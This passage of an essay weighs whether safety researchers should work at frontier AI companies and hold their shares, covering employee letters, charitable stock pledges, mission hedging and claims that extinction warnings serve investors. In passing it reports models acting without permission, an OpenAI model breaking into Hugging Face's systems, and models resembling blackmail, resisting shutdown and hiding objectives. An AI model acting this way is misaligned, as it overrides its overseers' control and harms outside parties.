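Carlsmith points out that, as a first approximation, an employee helps the institution do more of what it is already doing. A safety researcher can be an exception, but most employees should care a lot about whether their company makes the world safer. Anthropic answers that it has tried to start a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

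Anthropic could push other AI companies toward safer practices in a few ways. If it publishes a safety test and its models still sell, customers may ask other companies for the same test. Researchers who care about safety may want to work there, so rivals have to improve to hire them. Legislators can also require what one company has already shown to be practical. There is some evidence of this influence. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 on how its safeguards should grow with its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. But governments were pressing companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

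Rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing, so Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence them. But every model it releases to stay there gives rivals a reason to speed up. The claim is true only if rivals copy Anthropic's caution more than they try to match its pace.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He thinks a frontier company is unusually well placed to study the most capable models, show the public when they behave alarmingly, and support regulation. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff might be doing other useful work in that world. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would cripple it commercially.

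Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

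Adler was describing the opinions of people he knows, not the results of a survey. His remark is also compatible with much of what Anthropic says about itself. If the first company to build a superintelligence is the one most likely to lose control of it, the company in the lead could be both the most careful and the most dangerous. Evidence that Anthropic gets less careful as competition increases would do more to weaken the argument for a race to the top. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* provides some, reporting that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment it had promised to keep whatever its rivals did.

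In an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop once an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could tell, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve. Other companies might stop too and governments might finally act, or everyone might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on. This is a sensible way to think about a pause, but it makes a careful company's behaviour in the most likely emergency depend on its less careful rivals.

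### What employees have achieved from inside

In the worked example, whether the researcher should stay depended on her influence on colleagues. Several events in 2026 give some idea of how much influence employees have.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as that happens, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

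Hubinger, Nanda, Carlsmith and Coxon all signed the open letter, Coxon six weeks before he resigned. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, which shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. The total had reached 1,224 when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's rough staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

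Some signatories went further in their public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

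Outsiders could not have written this letter. A government can dismiss activists more easily than it can dismiss people who run the research at several of the companies concerned. The letter therefore supports the view that insiders have a useful public voice and can use it together while keeping their jobs.

The request is much weaker evidence that employees can change what their employers do. It was addressed to Washington and required nothing of the companies, and the people in charge signed it too. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, commented, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to Amodei, although he could reply that stopping alone would leave the race to his rivals. It doesn't apply to an ordinary engineer, who can't stop the company.

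The letter was also mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He compared its signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz thinks stronger wording would have lost too many signatures, and he is probably right. But the letter that more than a thousand insiders signed never mentions human extinction, which many of them fear.

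Nolan reports that, partly because of the concern expressed in the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission in the real world. But on August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The pauses in training come close to what people who stay hope to achieve. Someone had to recognise how serious the incidents were, and managers had to agree to pause. If everyone who worried about alignment had already left, the companies might have kept training. Many of the people involved probably owned shares in their companies, so owning shares does not seem to rule out such caution.

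But both companies also had commercial reasons to investigate. A model that acts without permission is a bad product. The companies were also preparing to list their shares when one of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It would be more impressive if safety staff stopped a model that customers would have loved but was dangerous to develop further.

Alex Turner had less success at Google DeepMind. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He made his case over lunch to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drew up his own framework, which Google never evaluated. Senior managers insisted that the company wouldn't give in, but it then quietly signed the deal, and Turner left.

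Turner could only try to persuade people, and he was arguing against a deal his company wanted. One case can't settle much, but an employee who stays mainly because senior people listen should ask whether those people have ever changed a decision as a result.

Working at an AI company can also give people more influence after they leave. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* notes that many people respect the opinions of former employees, and that one OpenAI whistleblower testified to a Senate committee. Josh Engels signed the July letter and left Google DeepMind's safety team soon afterwards. His warning of "immense harm" within five years reached a large general audience through Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Coxon's post would have had far fewer readers if he had never worked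 at the companies he criticised. This is a good reason to spend some time at an AI company, but a weaker reason to stay as the years pass.

### Why keep the shares?

None of this is a reason to own shares, so people who defend theirs by saying how much good they do at work haven't justified owning them. If the researcher in the example gave away all her shares tomorrow, her safety work, the next hire's work and the speed-up would be the same, and her influence on colleagues would probably be about the same too. Hendrycks advised xAI without owning any of it.

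Carlsmith treats whether to stay and whether to keep the stake as separate questions. In a comment on his essay, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares when his job might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release. He replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, but that the money was "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He wanted to be able to donate some of it. He also mentioned security, the freedom to choose his next job or fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children.

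His plan was to accept the shares for now, keep thinking, and give them up if he later decided he should. Meanwhile he would arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He also admits that he simply wants some of the money, which is refreshing. The plan's weakness is that he will have to judge the conflict of interest while he has it, and giving up the shares will cost him more every year if the company does well.

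One argument for taking the shares is that they are ordinary pay. Stock is a large part of what AI companies offer, so an employee who refuses it takes a big pay cut. Carlsmith worries that if people expected only safety researchers to refuse it, strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead. That is a good reason not to demand that safety staff work for much less than their colleagues.

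But companies could solve this problem by paying the same amount in cash, as Carlsmith also discusses. If they won't, employees can sell their shares whenever the rules allow. The argument shows that it is reasonable to be well paid, but it gives no reason to still own the shares three years later.

Another argument is that shares make employees independent of their salaries. Someone who needs next month's pay may keep quiet when a manager decides to skip a safety test, while an employee with $2 million in savings can object, get fired and live on $100,000 a year for twenty years. Carlsmith similarly says that fear of losing a cash salary can bias people too.

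Money in the bank makes it easier for an employee to speak up or resign, but shares help much less. An employee can't pay rent with shares that are still under a lock-up, and unvested shares are a reason to keep quiet until they vest. Even shares that the employee is free to sell are a poor safety net, because they may well lose much of their value in the same scandal that makes the employee want to resign. Selling shares early and putting the money into something else would make the employee more independent of the company.

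The best argument for keeping some shares is that they could help a researcher persuade colleagues. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that a researcher who calls for an expensive delay could tell colleagues that "we're in the same boat", because the delay will hurt the researcher's own shares as much as anyone's. Colleagues might take this better than a lecture from someone with nothing to lose. But the commenter thought the general public, who can't easily tell what is good for the company, will trust a speaker more if there is no conflict of interest.

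This argument seems plausible, and it is the only one of these that requires a person to keep their shares. It doesn't require many, since an employee who sold 90% of a large holding would still lose money from a delay and could still say so. The commenter was also imagining such a speech rather than reporting one that had worked.

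## The case for keeping shares in order to give them away

Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares partly so that he could donate some of them. About half of the company's staff take part in its programme for donating shares, and all seven founders have promised to give away most of theirs.

The argument for keeping shares to donate is that forfeited shares only benefit the other shareholders, while donated shares can pay for safety research, campaigns for regulation or malaria nets. It is a version of "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay. But an employee can also earn to give by selling shares at the first opportunity and donating the cash, so the argument needs a reason to hold on to them. One reason is that Anthropic adds to its employees' gifts. Another is mission hedging, the practice of owning assets that gain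 value in situations where one's cause needs more money.

### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share from a newer employee. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion in shares at a price of $95. That's an average of $2.30 for every dollar pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The company's older job advertisements offered the 3-for-1 match on up to half of an employee's grant, and later ones offered 1-for-1 on up to a quarter.

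Anthropic pays the match in what it calls Class N stock, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Class N has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing, so charities get the money but little say in how Anthropic behaves. Other shareholders bear the cost of $53 billion, about 3% of the company. The figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charitable giving, Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

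The company has also set aside shares of its own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company. Canelakes found in the filing that this was 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23. The fund might make large donations to established charities or give money directly to people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic says the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

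Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the first increase could come at about $124.50. If the board then added the full 2%, the fund's stake would rise from 5% to 7% of a company worth 50% more, making the stake worth 2.1 times its original value (1.4 × 1.5, ignoring any new shares issued in the meantime). The fund's value is therefore even more sensitive to the share price than an ordinary shareholder's stake is.

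The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the least certain. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, 80% of which would be worth $112 billion at the listing price. According to the prospectus, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give the shares or to whom. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei explained the pledge in January as a response to inequality, because he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That's a good reason to give money away, but it doesn't commit Amodei to spending any of it on preventing extinction.

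The founders could also give away nearly all their shares without losing control. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust appoints the majority of the board. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in directing those votes by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, so they could donate the other 98% and have the same say as before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

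In October Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). On the estimates above, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares come to a little under 10% of the company. The 80% that the seven founders have promised adds another 8% of the company. The claim therefore seems to depend heavily on the founders' promises, which they are free to withdraw.

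### Following $1 million through the match

Suppose a longer-serving employee has $2 million of Anthropic shares at the $83 listing price and pledges half of them. The company adds about 36,000 shares to her 12,000 or so, and a charity or donor-advised fund receives roughly 48,000 shares worth $4 million. She keeps her other $1 million.

The gift costs her less than $1 million. If she had paid almost nothing for the shares, lived in California and paid tax at the top rate, selling them could leave her owing about 37% of the proceeds in tax, with about $630,000 left to spend. American donors generally pay no tax on the gain when they give away shares they have held for over a year, and they can often deduct the gift from their taxable income. So she gives up at most $630,000 in spending money, and charities receive $4 million.

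The match also gives her a good reason not to sell first. Most Anthropic employees are still waiting for their lock-up to end, and the price could drop sharply before they can donate. But it would have to fall by three-quarters, to below $21, before her matched gift was worth less than the $1 million in cash she could have given by selling at $83. With a 1-for-1 match, it would have to fall by half. A colleague who forfeits $1 million of shares that qualify for the higher match also gives up the chance to send $4 million to charity.

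Four million dollars is a lot of money in AI safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Nine employees giving $1 million each through the 3-for-1 match could provide the same amount. If the employee in the example is an average researcher whom Anthropic could easily replace, her donation may well do more for safety than her work.

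However, the match only justifies keeping the shares until she gives them. The charity can sell all 48,000 the next day, and the match gives it no reason to sell or to hold. She also doesn't have to spend the money on safety. Pollard mentions global health and animal welfare among the causes hoping for a share, and Peter Singer, a philosopher who has influenced many donors in technology, sees a chance to reduce extreme poverty. These are excellent causes, but someone who wants to make up for working on a dangerous technology, as the benefit argument requires, would need to fund work that reduces the danger.

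### Donating OpenAI shares

OpenAI employees have had fewer chances to give. While the company is private, they need its permission to transfer shares, even to a charity. The Verge reported in November 2025 that, after years of requests from staff, OpenAI was letting eligible current and former employees donate some shares during a window of a few weeks. Employees who miss such a window can sell in a tender offer and donate the cash, but they may have to pay tax on the sale first. OpenAI isn't known to offer anything like Anthropic's match.

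Most of OpenAI's charitable wealth belongs to the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025 and puts the foundation's grants that year at about $41 million, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The proportion may rise quickly, since the foundation had only recently received much of this stake in a restructuring and shares in a private company are hard to spend. Still, the figures show that the value of shares held for charity can far exceed the amount given away.

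Anthropic's arrangements could allow a similar gap. American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.7 billion for a $74 billion endowment. No such rule applies to the Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns, or to donor-advised funds.

### Mission hedging

A donor who plans to give in several years has to decide what to own until then. The usual advice is to diversify, but the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in a 2017 paper that a charity might do better to invest in the companies it opposes, a strategy she called mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights climate change could own oil shares. If the world burned more oil than expected, the foundation would have more money to spend on the bigger problem. It would lose money if oil use collapsed, but it would then need the money less.

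The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar in AI shares becomes $3 if progress is fast and 50 cents if it is slow, while each dollar in a diversified fund becomes $1.75 either way. (These numbers are invented.) Both average $1.75, so someone who only wanted money would probably choose the fund because it is safer.

Now suppose that a dollar spent on safety does 2 units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is more urgent, and 1 unit if progress is slow. The AI shares produce 3 × 2 = 6 units in the fast world and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the slow one, an average of 3.25. The fund produces 3.5 and 1.75, an average of about 2.63. The donor does about 24% more good by owning AI shares, even though the shares make no more money on average than the fund.

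But a dollar may do only half a unit of good in the fast world, because there is too little time to use it well. The AI shares would then produce 1.5 units of good in the fast world and 0.5 in the other, while the fund would produce about 0.88 and 1.75.

| Good done per dollar spent | AI shares, on average | Diversified fund, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 if progress is fast, 1 if slow | 3.25 | 2.63 |
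| 0.5 if progress is fast, 1 if slow | 1.0 | 1.31 |

With these returns, the two investments come out equal when a dollar does exactly as much good in the fast world as in the slow one. In general:

average good done = average return × average good per dollar + covariance of the two

The covariance is +0.625 if the shares do well in the scenarios where money is most useful, and about −0.31 if they do well where it is least useful. So AI shares are the better choice only if money for safety is more useful when AI progress is fast, or if the shares have a higher average return.

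Money from the shares may go further if it is given later. Governments might by then pay attention to safety research they had ignored for years. AI systems that can do research would also let a charity turn money into safety work quickly, by paying for computing power instead of waiting years to train people.

On the other hand, fast progress leaves less time to spend the money. A grant-maker has to find a good project, and the project has to hire people and produce results before the important decisions are made. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard, "The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard." If humanity goes extinct before the money is spent, the money does no good, however much the shares have risen.

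The number of other donors with the same investment matters too. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. By Berger's estimate, that's four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only some of it would go to AI safety, but these donors would all be richest if AI progress is fast, and they would be looking for safety projects at the same time. Suppose there are good projects for $5 billion a year, and AI shareholders offer $2 billion if progress is slow and $12 billion if it is fast. The last dollar given would then achieve very little if progress is fast.

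Mission hedging is a weaker argument for keeping shares than it was a few years ago. In 2021 hardly anyone who funded AI safety owned shares in an AI company, so an investor who did could expect to have money when others didn't. By late 2026, Anthropic's staff and founders had promised tens of billions of dollars in a single company's stock. A donor who wants to be useful when AI progress is fast might now do better to give sooner, while safety groups still have to turn down good projects for lack of money. A donor who wants to relieve poverty has even less reason to hedge this way, unless they expect AI to make poor people much worse off.

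Even a donor who finds the argument convincing doesn't need shares in their own employer. Anthropic employees could donate enough to collect the full match, sell the rest when the rules allow, and buy shares in chipmakers, power companies and other AI developers. Those shares would also rise if AI progress were fast, and their value would depend much less on decisions the employees help make at work.

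### Investors who warn about AI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has warned about AI for longer than most people in the industry. He co-founded two organisations that study or campaign against existential risks, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

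Tallinn has said that he wanted to influence these companies from the inside and to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. Both are reasons for making the investment in the first place, so they differ from mission hedging, although he has also given large sums to safety research. They are much more plausible for an early investor than for an employee today. Each backer of a new company with few investors may have some influence and be hard to replace. Anthropic raised $81 billion at its listing, so someone who bought a few thousand shares that day did not meaningfully keep out a worse investor.

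Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that his strategy of gaining influence over AI companies by investing in them had not worked as he had hoped. He was glad that a company focused on safety existed but worried that it also added a competitor to the race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people, and that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from foreign spies. He then started a hedge fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

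His reason was mostly that he expected to make money. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that few investors understood what was coming, and that a firm that did could do very well. This is consistent with his warnings, since someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful should also expect some companies to profit from it. But it doesn't make the investment a form of safety work. The investment would become mission hedging if he promised to spend the profits on reducing the danger.

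Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have done more to separate warning about AI from profiting from it. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to global health, AI safety and other causes since 2014. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally.

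This transfer keeps most of the benefit of holding shares as a hedge. If AI progress is fast and Anthropic's shares rise, there is more money for good causes, and Moskovitz and Tuna cannot spend it on themselves. Employees can do almost the same thing by moving shares into a donor-advised fund as soon as they are allowed to. But the couple's spokesperson didn't disclose which nonprofit received the stake, so outsiders can't see whether it has sold the shares or who decides how to spend the money. Those details matter for judging whether Coefficient Giving can assess Anthropic fairly.

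### Will the money ever be given?

People who get rich often intend to give most of their money away later, but they may never do so if they have children, lose interest in the cause or decide they need a bigger safety margin. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones, because they believe the technology's dangers and benefits are near.

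A fortune can also disappear before its owner donates it. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away nearly everything he earned, and his foundation became a major funder of AI safety in 2022. FTX collapsed that November. Charities that had hired staff counting on his promises didn't get the money, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud. Anthropic is a far more substantial business than FTX was, and nobody has accused it of anything similar. But an honest company's shares can also lose value before the owner donates them, and charities can't spend the money until they receive it.

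Employees who are serious about giving can deal with much of this now by signing a binding agreement to donate a fixed number of shares on the first day the rules allow, and by choosing a date by which their donor-advised fund must pay out the money. Anthropic's founders could do this as well. They haven't donated their shares yet because the shares are locked up for longer than other people's, but the lockup doesn't prevent them from making their promise irrevocable.

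Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies, has a similar complaint about the Public Benefit Fund. ABC News quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was friendlier but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening. Anthropic has promised to explain later how it will govern the fund. Until it does, the public has only the company's word that it will spend the money well.

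### What a donor still gains from a high share price

Anthropic's founders would still have a large financial interest in the company after fulfilling their 80% pledges. At the listing price, the seven founders owned shares worth an average of about $20 billion each. If they all keep their pledges, they will have an average of about $4 billion each, and a 10% rise in the share price would add about $400 million to a stake of that size.

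Shares that people have donated can still influence them. Before her gift, the employee who put $1 million through the 3-for-1 match gained $100,000 from a 10% rise in the share price. Afterwards, if her donor-advised fund keeps the shares, the same rise gives her $400,000 more to direct to causes she cares about. A selfish person would find this much less tempting than personal wealth, but someone who cares deeply about malaria might find it more tempting and would feel no guilt about it.

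Imagine a meeting at Anthropic about whether to delay a model for three months of extra safety tests. Someone points out that the delay could lower the share price by 10%. At the price on November 23, the company's fund, its employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth about $144 billion, so the delay would take more than $14 billion from charity. An executive who would be ashamed to mention the effect on their own wealth could say this out loud, and colleagues might find it persuasive. It would be a bad argument if the tests noticeably reduced the chance of a catastrophe, but bad arguments are easier to accept when they seem generous. (Whether owning shares really does distort people's judgement is partly a question for psychologists, and there is a good deal of evidence on it.)

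The solution is for the charity or donor-advised fund to sell the shares soon after it receives them. But selling also ends the mission hedge, which only works if the charity keeps assets that rise with AI. An employee can get the match either way, though they have to choose between a clear conscience about the share price and a hedge in their employer's stock.

### Safety groups that depend on AI fortunes

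Donations can also create a conflict of interest for their recipients. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, whose $36 million grant came from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly rises and falls with the companies' share prices.

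Redwood's own case is less worrying than it sounds. It was investigating OpenAI, while Coefficient Giving's main funders made their fortune at Facebook and had invested in Anthropic. If anything, a skeptic might worry that Redwood would be too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. A better test will come when a group that gets most of its money from Anthropic's employees has to decide whether to publish something that could badly hurt Anthropic.

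The direct financial effect on such a group would usually be small. Suppose it has a budget of $10 million, 60% of it from donors who hold Anthropic shares, and it publishes a report that lowers the share price by 5%. If those donors cut their gifts in proportion, the group loses $300,000. Few reports would move the price that much, and a good one might attract new donors. The greater danger is that the group's staff might choose another topic without deciding to avoid this one, because they know their donors personally, agree with them about most things and would like the next grant.

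A fall in AI share prices would also hurt many safety groups at the same time. Canelakes calculates that the value of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell by $12 billion between November 19 and November 23. By Pollard's figures, that is more than Coefficient Giving had directed to all its causes in twelve years. No charity had to dismiss anyone that week, because the money hadn't arrived yet. If hundreds of researchers had already depended on it, some might have lost their jobs.

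Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that groups like his have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But having ten donors instead of one doesn't help much if all ten own the same stock. Safety groups would be more secure if donors sold their shares early and paid for several years of work in advance, with no right to take the money back. A group with three years' salaries in the bank can keep paying its staff even if it annoys its donors.

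## The charge that the warnings serve the shareholdings

Some critics suspect that people who own shares in AI companies warn of extinction to make those shares more valuable. Soon after Coxon resigned, *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) described critics who thought Anthropic and OpenAI had an interest in exciting investors and worrying the public. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op" that had taken a long time to prepare.

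Critics disagree about how the warnings are supposed to benefit shareholders. Some say that talk of doom advertises how powerful AI is. Others say that it leads to regulation only rich companies can afford to comply with, or that an ideological movement planned the whole campaign. These charges are worth checking separately because some of the evidence for one counts against another.

### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

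The charge that the warnings are advertising spread in 2023, after AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the science magazine Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that if people believe AI could end humanity, they will believe that a business without it will be left behind. He still thought most of the signatories were sincere. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology, repeated the charge in November 2026, calling the claim that AI will end civilisation "a great way to make it seem more powerful than it is".

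Most leaders of the companies that profit most from AI have played down fears about it. If those fears sold AI, these leaders should be spreading them. In 2023 Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told *Wired* he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as people. Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, told *The New Yorker* that AI worked no differently from a microwave.

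A sceptic can reply that Microsoft and Nvidia were already famous, while a new company needs attention. This fits Sam Altman's record fairly well. In 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and by late 2023 he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. But his record also fits an executive who learned that frightening customers and politicians is bad for business. Either way, an established company seems to gain little from such warnings, and Dario Amodei still puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

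Coxon's resignation would also have been a strange way to promote Anthropic's listing. Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft prospectus, and a day later Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) discussed a valuation above $1 trillion. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that banks preparing a listing try to prevent this sort of headline. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, thought no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply. Sacks, the Trump adviser, responded that the listing "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

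Valuations offer another rough test. Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet when Coxon's post appeared, so there was no share price reaction to measure. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO* reports a valuation of about $965 billion before the June filing, or about 21 times the company's annualized revenue of roughly $47 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At its November listing the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, again about 21 times revenue.

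Sales growth alone is therefore enough to explain the rise. Other things changed between May and November, so the warnings could still have had some effect in either direction. But bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion when Coxon resigned, and the company was valued well below that when it listed.

Anthropic does profit from a reputation for caution. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways the company's main selling point, and that it courts business customers by stressing safety. A bank choosing an AI model may well prefer the more cautious company. But Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is less likely to reassure the bank.

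### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus would be the obvious place to use extinction as a sales pitch. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in it, against 15,600 in Meta's, and says no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. Most coverage picked out one sentence, in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

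Anthropic also says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It warns that its ability to measure whether models are aligned may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. But the word count is a poor measure of how worried the company is about extinction, because many of the words are about other matters, such as computing contracts, the loss of big customers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

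American securities law explains much of this. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. The regulator wanted companies to focus on what reasonable investors would consider important, as National Law Review notes. The prospectus therefore presents extinction mostly as a business problem. Anthropic warns, for example, that a serious accident with anyone's AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business".

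Investors can sue over an important omission as well as a false statement, so leaving the subject out after Hubinger's public reply to Coxon would have been legally risky. Including it also protects the company, since shareholders who lose money after a disaster can't easily claim that nobody warned them. Anthropic had good legal reasons to print that sentence whether or not its executives believed it, so it is weak evidence of either sincerity or hype.

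It's more revealing that Anthropic said so little beyond what it had to. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and said the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, which the rule doesn't require it to discuss.

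Investors bought the shares despite the warning, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This doesn't show that the warning attracted them, or even that they disbelieved it, since extinction would wipe out every other investment too.

### Would regulation shut out rivals?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules meant to control them to their own advantage. In Ough's version, public worry leads to regulation, which makes it so expensive to experiment with new models that today's leaders never face real competition.

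Regulation can burden small AI companies more than large ones. If a new law cost every AI company, say, $10 million a year in tests and paperwork, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%.

Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If large AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups, they might have welcomed a bill like that, or asked for one with a lower threshold. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, who later complained of a psy op, supported it.

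The training cap Coxon wants would hurt the leading companies most, because they spend the most on training. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals by June, so a freeze would keep it there.

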